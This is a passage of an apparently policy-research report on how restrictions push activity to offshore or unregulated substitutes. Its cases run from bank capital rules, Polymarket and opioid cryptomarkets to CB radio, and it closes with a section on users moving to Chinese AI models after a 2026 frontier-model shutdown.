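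Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used this difference to measure leakage across 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches. The Authority's reviews concentrated on management systems and reporting, and changes in a bank's loan losses did not predict changes in its requirement. This makes it less likely that bad loans caused both the higher requirements and any cuts in lending. The researchers then looked at what each branch did when requirements rose at the regulated banks that lent to the same industries.

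Raising a bank's requirement by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%, cut its lending by about 7%. For each 1% that regulated banks' lending growth fell, growth at foreign branches rose by about 3%. The average branch lent only £630 million, compared with £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, but there were more branches. Combining these figures gives the leakage rate:

3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33

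The 3.0 figure is the average of estimates from six versions of the analysis, which ranged from 2.7 to 3.3. That range implies leakage of 30% to 36%, before allowing for statistical error in each estimate.

Aiyar and colleagues think the true rate was probably higher, because they did not count loans from banks abroad or money that companies raised by selling bonds. They expect these to matter less, since a lender needs local knowledge to judge most borrowers. In early results from a related study, they found that foreign groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in the UK shifted loans between the two, and that this leakage was larger than leakage between unrelated banks. Moving a loan within a group is easy because the bank already knows the customer.

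The lending moved offshore only in a legal sense, since the branches were in the UK and only their supervisor was foreign. The study measured how much lending moved but not how risky it was. If we simply multiply leakage by relative risk, the replacement loans would have had to be about three times as risky as the loans they replaced to cancel the benefit.

Regulators have since tried to close this gap. Under the international Basel III agreement, when one country raises a certain type of capital requirement, other countries apply the same increase to their own banks' lending there. This works because banking regulators already cooperate. Aiyar and colleagues expected it to eliminate leakage through branches. They warned against applying their one-third figure to other countries or later periods, because leakage depends on how large the unregulated lenders are.

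### The 2010 cap on currency leverage

A trader who uses leverage borrows from a broker to make a bigger bet. With leverage of 50:1, $1,000 controls $50,000 of currency, so a 2% move in the wrong direction wipes out the trader's $1,000. In October 2010 the CFTC capped the leverage that brokers could offer American customers at 50:1 for major currencies and 20:1 for others. European regulators let brokers set their own limits, which were almost always higher.

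*Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2017) compared 1,193 American traders with 1,479 European ones in the months before and after the cap. The data came from a social network that collected members' trades directly from their brokers, so traders could not hide their losses. The two groups were similar in age, experience and trading habits.

The Americans' monthly trading volume fell by 23% relative to the Europeans'. The Americans who used the most leverage had been losing an average of 44% of their money each month, and the cap reduced those losses by about 18 percentage points, or 40%. Traders who used little leverage saw no significant change. Most of the improvement came from lower trading costs, because people traded less and brokers earn money on each trade.

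Currency brokers' spare capital fell by about 25% relative to similar firms that did not serve these traders. About 25 brokers were registered in the US at the time of the cap, and only four remained by the time of the study. Heimer and Simsek suspect that lost revenue contributed to the decline. But the remaining brokers did not widen their spreads (the gap between their buying and selling prices).

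Americans couldn't easily switch to European rules, because a broker that operates in several countries has to apply each customer's home rules. It checks nationality with a passport or similar document and a linked domestic bank account. Anthropic had no such check for Fable 5.

The cap was also mild, since traders had used leverage above 50:1 on only 15% to 20% of their trades before it took effect. Someone who wants 100:1 and can still get 50:1 has less reason to move offshore than someone who can't trade at all, such as the 5,001st person who wanted to trade a PredictIt contract.

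However, some of the 23% drop may be trading that moved offshore. An American who opened an account with an unlicensed foreign broker outside the social network would have looked the same in the data as one who traded less. The drop in volume also became much smaller from February 2011, four months after the cap. Traders may have adapted to lower leverage by then, or some may have found ways around the cap. At least one large broker ignored the rule for several months and later paid heavy fines.

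Advance warning of a cap had much less effect than the cap itself. In January 2010 the CFTC proposed a stricter leverage limit of 10:1, and Google searches for "forex leverage" jumped that week. But Heimer and Simsek found no significant change in how much Americans traded or lost. Traders had nine months to prepare for a limit and showed no sign of leaving early.

### Polymarket's American customers

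The CFTC had much less success in keeping Americans off Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain and takes cryptocurrency. In January 2022 it fined the company, then based in New York, $1.4 million for offering contracts without registering (CFTC (2022)). It also ordered Polymarket to wind down every market that did not comply with US law. Polymarket moved offshore and blocked US internet addresses.

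Polymarket then grew far beyond any legal American market for political bets. *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning* (Schwartz, 2024) reported in October 2024 that users had bet $2.7 billion on the presidential race, by Polymarket's own count. Two research firms found widespread wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busier, so the real figure was lower. PredictIt's caps held each contract to $4.25 million. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because trading volume counts the same dollar every time it changes hands. But PredictIt's caps were meant to limit the incentive to interfere with an election for profit, and by 2024 anyone tempted to do so could bet much more offshore.

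Blocking US addresses was a weak barrier because Americans can use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. A week after the election, CoinDesk's *Polymarket's Probe Highlights Challenges of Blocking U.S. Users (and Their VPNs)* (2024) reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Polymarket had let Americans trade. Legal experts told CoinDesk that blocking addresses might not be enough to satisfy US regulators.

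A June 2026 study by the Rutgers University statistician Harry Crane gave the first major public estimate of how much trading on Polymarket's banned offshore platform came from the United States. He couldn't see where traders were, so he inferred it from when they traded and what they bet on, since Americans trade more during the American day and care more about American sports. According to *Americans Are Trading Billions of Dollars on Polymarket’s Banned Offshore Platform* (2026), he attributed about 30% of Polymarket's volume from May 2025 to April 2026 to people in the United States, including roughly half of its sports trading.

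He estimates that Americans accounted for between $10.6 billion and $26.7 billion of Polymarket's $55.6 billion total volume for the year, or 19% to 48%. His method would count a Canadian who watches American football in the evening as American, and it might miss an American who trades at 4 a.m. Charles Martineau, a finance professor who has studied Polymarket, called the method imperfect but reasonable.

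The study's funding is another reason for caution. The Coalition for Prediction Markets, a lobbying group whose members include Polymarket's main American rival, Kalshi, commissioned and paid for the study. Crane kept editorial control, but evidence of a large offshore market helps the group argue for lighter rules at home. In an April comment letter, Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara had told the CFTC that restricting regulated exchanges without dealing with offshore ones would push more trading beyond the agency's reach.

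The 30% figure measures how much of Polymarket's business came from Americans. It is not a leakage rate, which would measure how much of the trading targeted by the ban continued despite it. Researchers would need to know how much Americans would have traded on Polymarket without a ban to calculate that rate. The closest available figure is the offshore share of all American prediction-market trading, which the same research puts at 12.5% to 31.5%, according to Traders Union's *U.S. offshore prediction market activity reaches up to $34 billion, report says*.

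By then Americans had better legal options. In 2024 Kalshi had won a court case against the CFTC over election contracts, and trading on regulated platforms grew quickly afterward. The figures below combine totals from Traders Union and Chepkova (2026), *The CFTC’s New Rulebook Doesn’t Reach a $34 Billion Offshore Prediction Market*. The offshore column includes customers from every country.

| Period | Regulated US platforms | Offshore platforms | Offshore share |
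|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.6 billion | $14.2 billion | 84% |
| 2025 | $25.4 billion | $39.6 billion | 61% |
| 12 months to April 2026 | $74 billion | $93.9 billion | 56% |

Chepkova concludes that regulated platforms draw users away from offshore ones when they offer a competitive product. This may be true, but the trading totals don't show it. Offshore trading nearly tripled in 2025, growing by about $25 billion, slightly more than regulated trading did. The offshore share fell because regulated trading started from almost nothing. Many of Kalshi's customers may have been new to prediction markets rather than former Polymarket users.

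Polymarket's return to the US is a better test. It bought QCEX, an exchange that already had a US license, and opened a separate American platform at the end of 2025. The new platform takes dollars and offers far fewer contracts, according to the Associated Press's *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). In April 2026 it handled $1.3 billion, compared with $9 billion on the international platform, according to the Pew Research Center. If Americans still accounted for 30% of the international platform's trading that month, they traded about $2.7 billion there, about twice as much as on the legal platform. Even at 19%, the low end of Crane's range, the total would be about $1.7 billion.

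A legal substitute from the same company apparently did not bring most of the American trading back within its first few months. One reason is that the offshore version offers more to bet on, including military action. Another is anonymity, since many offshore platforms do not check customers' identities. In April the Justice Department charged a special forces soldier with using classified information about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to make around $400,000 on Polymarket. Traders with secret information have an unusually strong reason to avoid an exchange that checks identities. If there are many of them, the trading that stays offshore is riskier than what returns to the United States.

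The CFTC has done little about the American customers. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said in May that he was willing to pursue bad actors abroad case by case. But the 267-page framework the agency proposed in June does not mention Polymarket or offshore platforms.

### Swarm's satellites

In December 2017 the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, refused to let Swarm Technologies, a California start-up, launch four satellites about the size of paperback books. It doubted that the networks that track objects in orbit could reliably follow anything so small, and operators can't steer around a satellite they can't see. Swarm took the project abroad and launched the satellites the next month on an Indian rocket.

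Leakage was complete, and the substitute was just as risky, because a satellite launched from India can hit the same spacecraft as one launched from Florida. The FCC's refusal failed to stop the first launch, but Swarm still had to return to the FCC because it wanted American customers and needed licenses to serve them. In December 2018 it agreed to pay $900,000, accept closer supervision and notify the FCC before future launches. The FCC licensed it to operate 150 satellites the following year.

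### Satellite and encryption exports

Export controls can push customers to foreign suppliers as well as push companies abroad. In 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons. Congress had ordered the change after American companies investigating failed Chinese launches gave China technical help that might improve its missiles. The American share of the global commercial satellite market then fell. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, began selling satellites advertised as free of parts covered by the American arms rules, and Chinese rockets launched some of them.

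That sales pitch is good evidence that American companies lost some orders because of the rules, but the number is much harder to estimate. Telecommunications companies cut back on satellites after the dot-com crash, and European manufacturers were already improving with government support, so the American share might have fallen anyway. The currency study could compare Americans with Europeans who faced no cap, but the satellite industry had no comparison group. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list.

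Encryption software was easier to replace. For much of the 1990s, American companies could freely export mass-market encryption only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that by 1997 a graduate student with a network of university computers could find the right one in under four hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key, which customers could buy in the United States, was far beyond anyone's ability to guess.

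Opponents of US export controls on encryption counted foreign products to show that buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. They judged the foreign products about as good as American ones on average. The US government loosened the controls substantially in January 2000.

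A list of products shows that people could switch, but not how many did. A criminal or foreign government that wanted strong encryption could get it easily, so leakage was probably high among those whom American intelligence agencies cared about most. Ordinary users mostly kept the encryption that came with their web browser, and outside the United States that was often the weak version. The controls may therefore have worked best on ordinary users, who posed the least danger.

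### Early-stage drug trials

Drug companies can move a trial abroad without giving up the American market. Australia's main route for trials has no equivalent of the FDA's 30-day wait. An ethics committee reviews the study, and the sponsor then only has to notify the national regulator. Small companies can also get a refund from the Australian government of up to 43.5% of their eligible research spending.

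China used to be slow to approve drug trials, but since 2018 a sponsor has been able to start one if the national drug regulator does not object within 60 working days. In 2025 China cut the wait to 30 working days for some innovative drugs. Chinese hospitals can also run some early researcher-initiated studies without waiting for the regulator.

American companies have run more of their first human studies in Australia and China, but the FDA's rules can't explain all of the increase. A company that moves to Australia gets both a faster start and a large refund. One that goes to China may want lower costs and faster patient recruitment. If the FDA dropped its 30-day wait, many of these trials would probably stay where they are.

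Moving a trial abroad also differs from moving a bet, because the company still needs FDA approval to sell the drug in the United States. Patients abroad bear the early risk, and the FDA gives up control over how they are protected. But it accepts foreign data only if the trial met recognized ethical and scientific standards and the agency can inspect the site if necessary. Total risk to Americans might fall, since a drug that proves dangerous in a foreign trial may never be sold in the United States. Whether total risk falls for patients worldwide depends on whether foreign ethics committees catch the problems the FDA would have caught.

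### What makes leakage high or low

These cases differ in how hard it was to get around the rule and in what people found when they did.

| Restriction | How to get around it | Need for the home market | Quality of the substitute | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK capital rules | Borrow from a foreign branch nearby | High; borrowers and branches were in the UK | A similar loan | About a third |
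| Currency leverage cap | Find a broker that doesn't check nationality | Low for traders, high for licensed brokers | More leverage, less protection | Probably low; not measured |
| Polymarket ban | Use a VPN and cryptocurrency | Low at first | More contracts and more privacy | Large; rate unknown |
| Refusal of Swarm's launch | Book a foreign rocket | High | The same orbit | Complete for one launch |
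| Satellite export rules | Buy from a European company | Low for foreign buyers | Good | Disputed |
| Encryption export rules | Use foreign software | Low | About equal | Probably high among determined users |
| US drug-trial rules | Run the trial abroad | High | Data the FDA can accept | Unknown |

The comparison between currency trading and Polymarket is the most useful, because in both cases the CFTC was trying to restrain amateurs making risky bets online. The currency brokers checked passports and bank accounts, while Polymarket checked internet addresses. This suggests that the difficulty of moving offshore matters a great deal. But Polymarket's customers faced a complete ban, while the currency traders could still do most of what they had done before. Strict identity checks might have worked less well if the CFTC had banned currency trading altogether.

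A regulator gets a second chance to control a company that moves offshore if the company needs the home market. Swarm and drug companies could do their early work abroad but had to return to an American agency before selling to Americans. Polymarket was able to support itself for almost four years with customers in other countries and Americans who hid their location. It came back when it wanted to advertise openly and sign deals with American sports leagues. A threat to bar a company from the home market is therefore strongest when the company can't serve that market secretly.

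Regulators can also reach companies much more easily than customers. The CFTC could fine Polymarket and the currency broker that ignored its cap, but to stop the remaining offshore trading it would have to find thousands of Americans using VPNs. Under Basel III, foreign regulators apply the same rule, which avoids this problem. Without that kind of agreement, a government has to rely on the foreign substitute being worse, more expensive or harder to reach. AI users can sometimes switch just by opening an account with a Chinese provider or downloading its model, which is closer to using foreign encryption software than to buying a foreign satellite.

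### Missing evidence

Only the UK bank study gives a leakage rate, and none of these cases gives a reliable figure for how dangerous the displaced activity was. Researchers also know little about who moves. The soldier charged over his Maduro bets may be typical of the people who stay offshore or a rare exception.

Polymarket's return to the United States could help researchers measure leakage. Its international trades are on a public blockchain, so researchers could apply Crane's method to the months before and after the American platform opened. Suppose the legal platform gained $1 billion a month in trading, and estimated American trading offshore fell $400 million a month below its earlier trend. At most 40% of the new legal trading would have come back from offshore, and the rest would be new or would have come from competitors such as Kalshi. The study would also have to allow for elections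 and sports seasons, which change how much people bet.

The FDA could ask drug sponsors that submit foreign data why they ran their first trial abroad, and whether a faster American review would have kept them in the United States. But companies might exaggerate the burden of the rules in the hope of changing them. A more convincing test would be to shorten the review for a randomly chosen group of low-risk drugs and see whether more of their sponsors run their first trials in the United States. If they don't, the wait for FDA review was not the reason sponsors went to Australia.

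## Do users turn to unregulated substitutes at home?

People can escape a rule without leaving the country by changing the provider, the product or its legal form. A borrower can go to a lender that isn't a bank, and a pharmacy that may no longer copy a weight-loss drug can change the dose and call the result personalized. This usually takes less effort than moving offshore, since the user needs no VPN or foreign account. In principle, officials can also correct it more easily, because the substitute is still subject to the same government. The results can differ widely, as the cases of mortgages, painkillers and two-way radios show.

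### Mortgages from shadow banks

Shadow banks, which don't take deposits, nearly doubled their share of new US home loans from 2007 to 2015. The fastest-growing ones made their loans online, so Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, tried to work out how much of this growth came from better technology and how much from tighter rules on banks.

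Traditional banks had come to face higher capital requirements, new constraints on mortgage servicing rights (the right to collect borrowers' payments for a fee), and more lawsuits over mortgages. Some also got a different supervisor when the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision. These burdens varied from place to place because each local market had its own mix of banks. Banks cut back more in the markets where they faced more constraints, and shadow banks "partially filled these gaps". If technology alone had caused the change, shadow banks should have gained about as much where banks' burdens were light as where they were heavy.

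This comparison shows that regulation mattered, but not how much it mattered nationally. To estimate the national effect, Buchak and colleagues built a model of mortgage lending. In it, regulation accounts for roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for roughly 30%. A 2017 draft put the figures at up to 55% and 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, so the split depends on modeling choices.

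The 60% figure is the share of the growth in shadow banks' market share that regulation explains, not a leakage rate. If their market share had grown from 25% to 50%, regulation would explain about 15 of the 25 percentage points, but this wouldn't show how much lending banks gave up because of regulation. Shadow banks filled the gaps only partially, so the leakage rate was below 100%, and some borrowers presumably went without a loan.

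Many customers also had reasons to switch that had nothing to do with regulation. Online lenders charged 14 to 16 basis points more than other lenders, or about $300 a year on a $200,000 loan, and customers appeared to pay the extra for a better product with a faster application.

It is hard to say whether the new loans were more dangerous. In an earlier draft, Buchak and colleagues reported that shadow banks gained more among less creditworthy borrowers, but those borrowers might have been just as likely to default on a bank loan. A shadow bank's failure also doesn't threaten insured deposits, which bank capital rules help protect. But the online lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages and guarantee them to investors. Part of the risk that left the banks therefore ended up with institutions that taxpayers had already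 rescued in 2008. These findings don't show whether total risk rose, and most of the growth came after the housing crash, so the loans had not yet been through a severe downturn.

In a later paper that accounted for the roles of banks and shadow banks, Buchak and colleagues found that disruptions in the mortgage resale market affected lending much more than changes in capital requirements did. This may be because a capital rule mainly changes who makes a loan, while a disruption in the resale market affects the lenders that would otherwise have made the loan instead.

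### Hydrocodone and online drug sales

On October 6, 2014, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) tightened the rules on hydrocodone combination products, which mix an opioid with a milder painkiller and were then the most widely prescribed opioids in the United States. Doctors could prescribe them in fewer circumstances, and patients needed a new prescription each time instead of an automatic refill. Prescriptions fell by 26% between June 2013 and June 2015, though that period began before the rule.

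Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids*, checked whether the missing demand had moved to cryptomarkets, hidden websites where people buy drugs with cryptocurrency. They used software to copy the listings on 31 of these sites, typically every two weeks, from September 2013 to July 2016. They couldn't observe sales directly, so they counted customer reviews, which earlier researchers estimated buyers left for about 71% of purchases.

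They then ran an interrupted time series analysis, which fits a trend line to the data and lets its slope change on the day of the rule. If opioids' share of sales starts to climb faster at that point, and other drugs and other countries show no such change, the rule is a likely cause. The table gives the estimated effect after the rule on each category's share of all drug sales, in percentage points per year.

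| Category | US sellers | Sellers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription opioids | +3.9 | −0.2 |
| Prescription sedatives | +0.8 | −1.5 |
| Prescription steroids | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Prescription stimulants | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Other prescription drugs | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Illicit opioids, such as heroin | −4.2 | −0.7 |

By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7% of drug sales by US sellers. The model's estimate for the share without the rule is 6.7%, with an uncertainty range of 3.7% to 9.6%.

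Buyers turned to stronger opioids, not just the pills they could no longer get. Hydrocodone's share of online prescription-opioid sales barely changed. Oxycodone, which is stronger, gained first. Fentanyl, which is much stronger still, went from the least purchased of the four main products in the three months before the rule to the second most purchased by July 2016. Martin and colleagues suggest that people may have come for hydrocodone and then found more potent drugs on the same sites. Hydrocodone's flat share is compatible with this explanation because prescription opioids were growing as a share of all drug sales, so hydrocodone was too.

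In the last row of the table, illicit opioids lost about as much share as prescription opioids gained, although that result only just reached statistical significance. Some of the change may therefore have come from existing customers who switched from heroin to pills, rather than from patients whose doctors had stopped prescribing. The study can't distinguish between these groups because it has no data on individual buyers.

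The study also measured opioids' share of sales, not the amount sold. If total sales on these sites had halved, opioids could have doubled their share without anyone buying an extra pill. Researchers put the sites' worldwide drug sales at only hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Seven percentage points of a $300 million market would be $21 million, and US sellers had only part of that market. This could hardly have replaced a quarter of the prescriptions for the country's most popular opioid, so these sites did not make up for most of the fall in legal supply. Some patients moved to weaker products, such as Tylenol with codeine. Others may have bought from street dealers, whom the study didn't cover.

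#### Did more people die?

A person who replaces a hydrocodone pill with fentanyl from an anonymous seller is in much more danger, because the drug is stronger, nobody checks its quality, and no doctor is watching for signs of addiction. If the substitute is ten times as deadly per user, the restriction stops saving lives on net once a tenth of the people it cuts off switch to it.

*Tighter prescribing regulations drive illicit opioid sales*, an editorial that accompanied the study, argued that this trade-off had gone badly for the country. As opioid prescribing fell after 2010, deaths from heroin and then fentanyl rose sharply, and by 2018 prescription opioids contributed to only one in four overdose deaths. Records from West Virginia are consistent with this argument. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* found that overdose patterns in the state began to change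 close to the time in 2011 when legal opioid shipments started to fall. Many researchers instead blame the shift to illicit opioids on a new version of OxyContin that was harder to abuse, but that version had appeared more than a year before the patterns began to change.

These trends still don't show that the hydrocodone rule increased total deaths. Heroin deaths had been rising for years before 2014, and fentanyl was spreading through the illicit supply for reasons unrelated to the rule. Stricter prescribing may also have kept some people from becoming dependent, and that benefit would appear more slowly than deaths among people who were already dependent. In a University of Manchester press release, one of the researchers, David Décary-Hétu, said that online dealers were responding to existing demand for illicit opioids rather than creating it. On that view, whether a restriction backfires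 depends largely on how many people are already dependent when it starts and whether they can get treatment.

### Citizens Band radio

In 1958 the FCC opened radio channels for the public to talk over short distances. The service, called Citizens Band or CB, required a license but no proof of need, and by 1975 an examiner spent about two minutes on each application. Users were supposed to identify themselves by call sign and keep to business and necessary personal messages, but many chatted for fun under names like Silver Fox and Bootlegger, and truckers warned each other about police radar.

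The substitute for licensed citizens band (CB) radio was to use the same radio without a license. When the FCC inspected trucks with CB sets, nearly 57% of the operators had no license, according to *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Truckers may not have been typical, and nobody had a reliable national figure. The FCC thought about a third of serious violators were unlicensed, while other estimates ran from 50% to 80%.

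The penalties gave people little reason to apply for a license. The FCC could fine license holders for breaking its rules, usually $25 after a routine reduction, but it could not fine anyone else. An unlicensed operator who committed the same offense normally got a warning letter. Criminal prosecution was possible, but a 1974 Justice Department memo called the CB rules "virtually unenforceable" because violations were hard to detect and prosecutors and courts considered them harmless, according to the Knight Institute's *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* (2020).

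Enforcement was also slow. The FCC had planned 13 traveling teams to track down violators but could afford only four, and GAO watched them take as long as an hour to find one person. In the 1974 fiscal year the agency issued 1,159 fines, very roughly one for every thousand licenses.

Some people operated CB radios illegally only because licenses were slow to arrive. Buyers had been waiting months, and FCC commissioner Quello (1976) said these delays had often led to illegal operation. By then the FCC had begun offering temporary permits that let buyers transmit almost at once. Manufacturers and user groups told the White House in June 1976 that the permits had ended the frustration. White House papers filed with Keller (1976), *White House Meeting on CB Radio*, also show that all these representatives wanted to keep licensing because it reminded users that they were responsible for how they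 used their radios. The president's economic advisers thought licensing did nothing for law enforcement. By October 1976, the number of licenses had grown from less than one million to over five million in under three years.

#### Was unlicensed use more harmful?

Unlicensed CB radio operators used the same equipment and committed the same kinds of violations as licensed ones. An unlicensed operator probably caused about as much interference as a licensed one, though the FCC had less leverage over unlicensed operators. The licensing requirement therefore probably didn't increase total harm, but did little to reduce it. The FCC received 31,000 complaints about CB in the 1975 fiscal year, many about interference with television and other home electronics.

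The limit on channels did push some CB users onto frequencies where they could do more harm. CB had only 23 channels, and the FCC believed that crowding drove some users off them. Since 1966 it had caught CB users on 84 frequencies that belonged to government agencies and other radio services, where a conversation could interrupt official business instead of just annoying other hobbyists. The FCC added 17 channels in 1976.

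Crowding also drove away people who followed the rules. GAO surveyed businesses whose CB licenses were about to expire, and 31% of those that answered did not intend to renew. Among the businesses that were undecided or planned to leave, 63% still needed radio service. Hobby chatter was the most common complaint. A regulator that saw only the lapsed licenses might have concluded that demand for radio service was falling.

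In the *Communications Amendments Act of 1982*, Congress allowed the FCC to authorize CB use without individual licenses, provided that users obeyed its other rules. The FCC rewrote the CB rules the next year. Operating without a license was no longer an offense, so leakage from licensed to unlicensed use fell to zero without any change in how people used their radios.

The FCC kept its rules on equipment, such as a ban on the amplifiers that some users bought to boost their signals. It could enforce these rules against manufacturers and shops, which are much easier to find than someone transmitting from a moving truck. The House Committee on Commerce reported in *State and Local Enforcement of Regulations Regarding Use of Citizens Band Radio* (2000) that only "a small number of people" were still causing harmful interference, though illegal amplifiers remained a recurring problem. The improvement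 may have come more from CB's decline in popularity than from the new rules.

In Britain, by contrast, CB radio was illegal until 1981, although many people used it anyway. The government then offered a licensed service, and by May 1982 it had issued more than 250,000 licenses, according to Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament. Some of those licenses must have gone to people who had been breaking the law, but the total doesn't show how many.

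### How far these cases apply to narrow permissions

None of these rules was a narrow permission. Capital requirements raise a bank's costs but leave it free to lend, the DEA's rule applied to every doctor and patient, and almost anyone could get a CB license. A narrow permission could cause more leakage, since it shuts most users out completely.

The hydrocodone rule is the closest comparison, because a doctor decides who gets the drug, much as a developer or an official decides who becomes a trusted partner. But the patients who lost access had already been taking the drug, and some were dependent on it. People who have never used a restricted product may not miss it as much, so taking a product away from existing users is likely to push more people to unregulated substitutes than limiting it from the start.

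CB's lesson about penalties applies more directly. If permission holders must file reports and risk fines, but people using substitutes don't, the permission's terms give people a reason not to apply. A regulator can reduce this problem by making the permission quick to get and valuable to hold, or by gaining some power over people who don't apply.

### What to measure in a new market

Discussing financial stability in a 2019 lecture, Amit Seru, an economist who co-wrote the mortgage study, argued that regulators should analyze a policy's effects on banks and shadow banks side by side (Seru 2019). In any new market, officials would need to start counting both the regulated product and its likely substitutes before a restriction begins. They should count amounts as well as shares and include a comparison group that the restriction doesn't affect.

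They also need to count at comparable times. The FCC judged its enforcement teams by comparing the number of violations before and after each visit, but it often took the second count on a Sunday evening, when people may use their radios differently. The FCC would have learned more by inspecting a random sample of CB users at random times than it did from years of complaints about how many people lacked licenses.

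Regulators could learn the most about substitution from a lottery. Suppose 1,000 qualified organizations apply for a permission limited to 500, and officials choose at random. Six months later, the winners average 40 hours a month on the permitted product and 10 on a substitute, while the losers average none on the permitted product and 26 on the substitute. Exclusion has removed 40 hours of permitted use and added 16 hours of substitute use, so the leakage rate is 40%. The substitute would have to be 2.5 times as risky per hour as the permitted product to cancel the benefit of exclusion.

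A lottery among qualified applicants can't show what dangerous users do, because they are unlikely to apply or to answer a survey honestly. To study them, investigators have to start with the harm and trace it back to the product that was used. *Regulating quasi-legal markets*, a study of state laws against clinics that hand out opioids too freely, does this by looking at deaths from prescription opioids separately from deaths from heroin or synthetic opioids. If a law cuts prescription deaths by 100 and raises the others by 150 relative to similar states, it has shifted deaths to other drugs and increased the total, even if sales at the regulated clinics have collapsed. Officials in another market could make the same comparison if investigators recorded which product was involved in every serious incident, including products that no permission covers.

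## Did restricting frontier models push users to other models?

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone on June 12, 2026, its customers could turn to many other models, including Chinese open-weight ones that cost far less. The shutdown was a rough natural experiment because researchers can look at what customers did after an outside event suddenly changed their options. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, republished from Nikkei Asia, concluded that the government's intervention led more American companies to adopt Chinese models.

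The evidence comes from OpenRouter, an American service that lets more than 8 million users, mostly engineers, switch between over 400 models. It measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the last week of June, users ran 25 trillion tokens through Chinese models, more than double the figure for the end of May and 78% more than they ran through American models.

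### What else changed in June

Chinese models had been gaining for months. At the start of the year, their volume on OpenRouter was less than half that of American models, and they first took the weekly lead in February, according to *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026). *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the four most-used models in the week of the shutdown all came from Chinese companies. But the order arrived late that Friday, so most of the week's use came before it.

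Still, June was unusual. According to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Chinese volume grew sevenfold from March to August. If it doubled in June, it grew 3.5-fold over the other four months, or about 37% a month. At that rate, weekly volume would have risen from 12.5 trillion tokens at the end of May to about 17 trillion by the end of June, instead of 25 trillion. The order and everything else peculiar to June would account for the difference of about 8 trillion tokens a week.

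The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, so weekly totals can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of a good new model. GLM-5.2 ranked fifth out of about 500 models in one large test, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at acting as an agent. Z.ai also used the shutdown in its marketing, writing that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people".

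Price is the other obvious explanation. A million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, according to Gordon. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said in late June that moving work to Chinese models, along with other steps, had cut its AI spending nearly in half. The start-up Lindy AI cut the cost of running its assistant by 90% when it replaced Anthropic's models with DeepSeek's, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

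Chinese models' low prices also make token counts a poor guide to lost business. According to KrASIA, GLM and Kimi cost about a twentieth as much as Anthropic's latest models. If that ratio held for all Chinese and American models, Chinese developers would earn only 9% as much as American developers from 78% more tokens. The real figure is higher because many American models cost much less than Anthropic's best, but American developers probably still earned most of the revenue.

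The order also took away a product that hardly anyone depended on yet, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Willison (2026) reproduces billing data from companies that use Ramp, a corporate card provider. Even in July, when Fable 5 was available all month, it made up only 8% of their spending on Anthropic's models, while Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout the shutdown, made up 28%. For most Fable 5 customers, the easiest substitute was whichever Claude model they had used the week before.

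KrASIA also reports that Google's and OpenAI's shares of usage on OpenRouter shrank in June, although the June 12 order didn't apply to either company. It attributes the decline to customers' growing fear that any American model could suddenly become unavailable. If so, the order drove away customers who still had access, which is another reason for officials to publish their criteria and give notice.

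### After July 1

If many customers had switched only because Fable 5 was missing, some should have come back when it returned on July 1, but the available figures show no sign of this. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that Chinese models took all five top places on OpenRouter for the first time in July. eWeek cites estimates that Chinese models handled 63% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first week of July and roughly 60% later that month, up from less than 10% a year earlier. The two July figures come from different outlets, so the small drop between them may not reflect a real change.

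The totals are also hard to reconcile unless they are based on different definitions. Cheng wrote on July 23 that Chinese volume was more than four times American volume, but three weeks earlier the Chinese lead was 78%.

The lack of a rebound after Fable 5 came back fits the price explanation best, since Chinese models were still cheap, but it doesn't rule out the order as a partial cause. A company that rewrote its software for a new model in June had little reason to rewrite it again in July, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave customers another reason to stay with Chinese models from mid-July.

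OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Sacra estimates its revenue at $140 million a year, and a fee of about 5% implies that customers spend about $2.8 billion a year through it. Those customers chose a service built for switching, so they probably switch more readily than a bank with an annual contract. OpenRouter's data excludes Anthropic's direct sales and anything people run on their own computers. The 25 trillion figure also covers customers in every country, so it can't show by itself what American companies did.

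The order may have contributed to the growth in June, but price and GLM-5.2 could explain all of it. Nobody can calculate a leakage rate from these data, because no published figure shows what Fable 5's customers did.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

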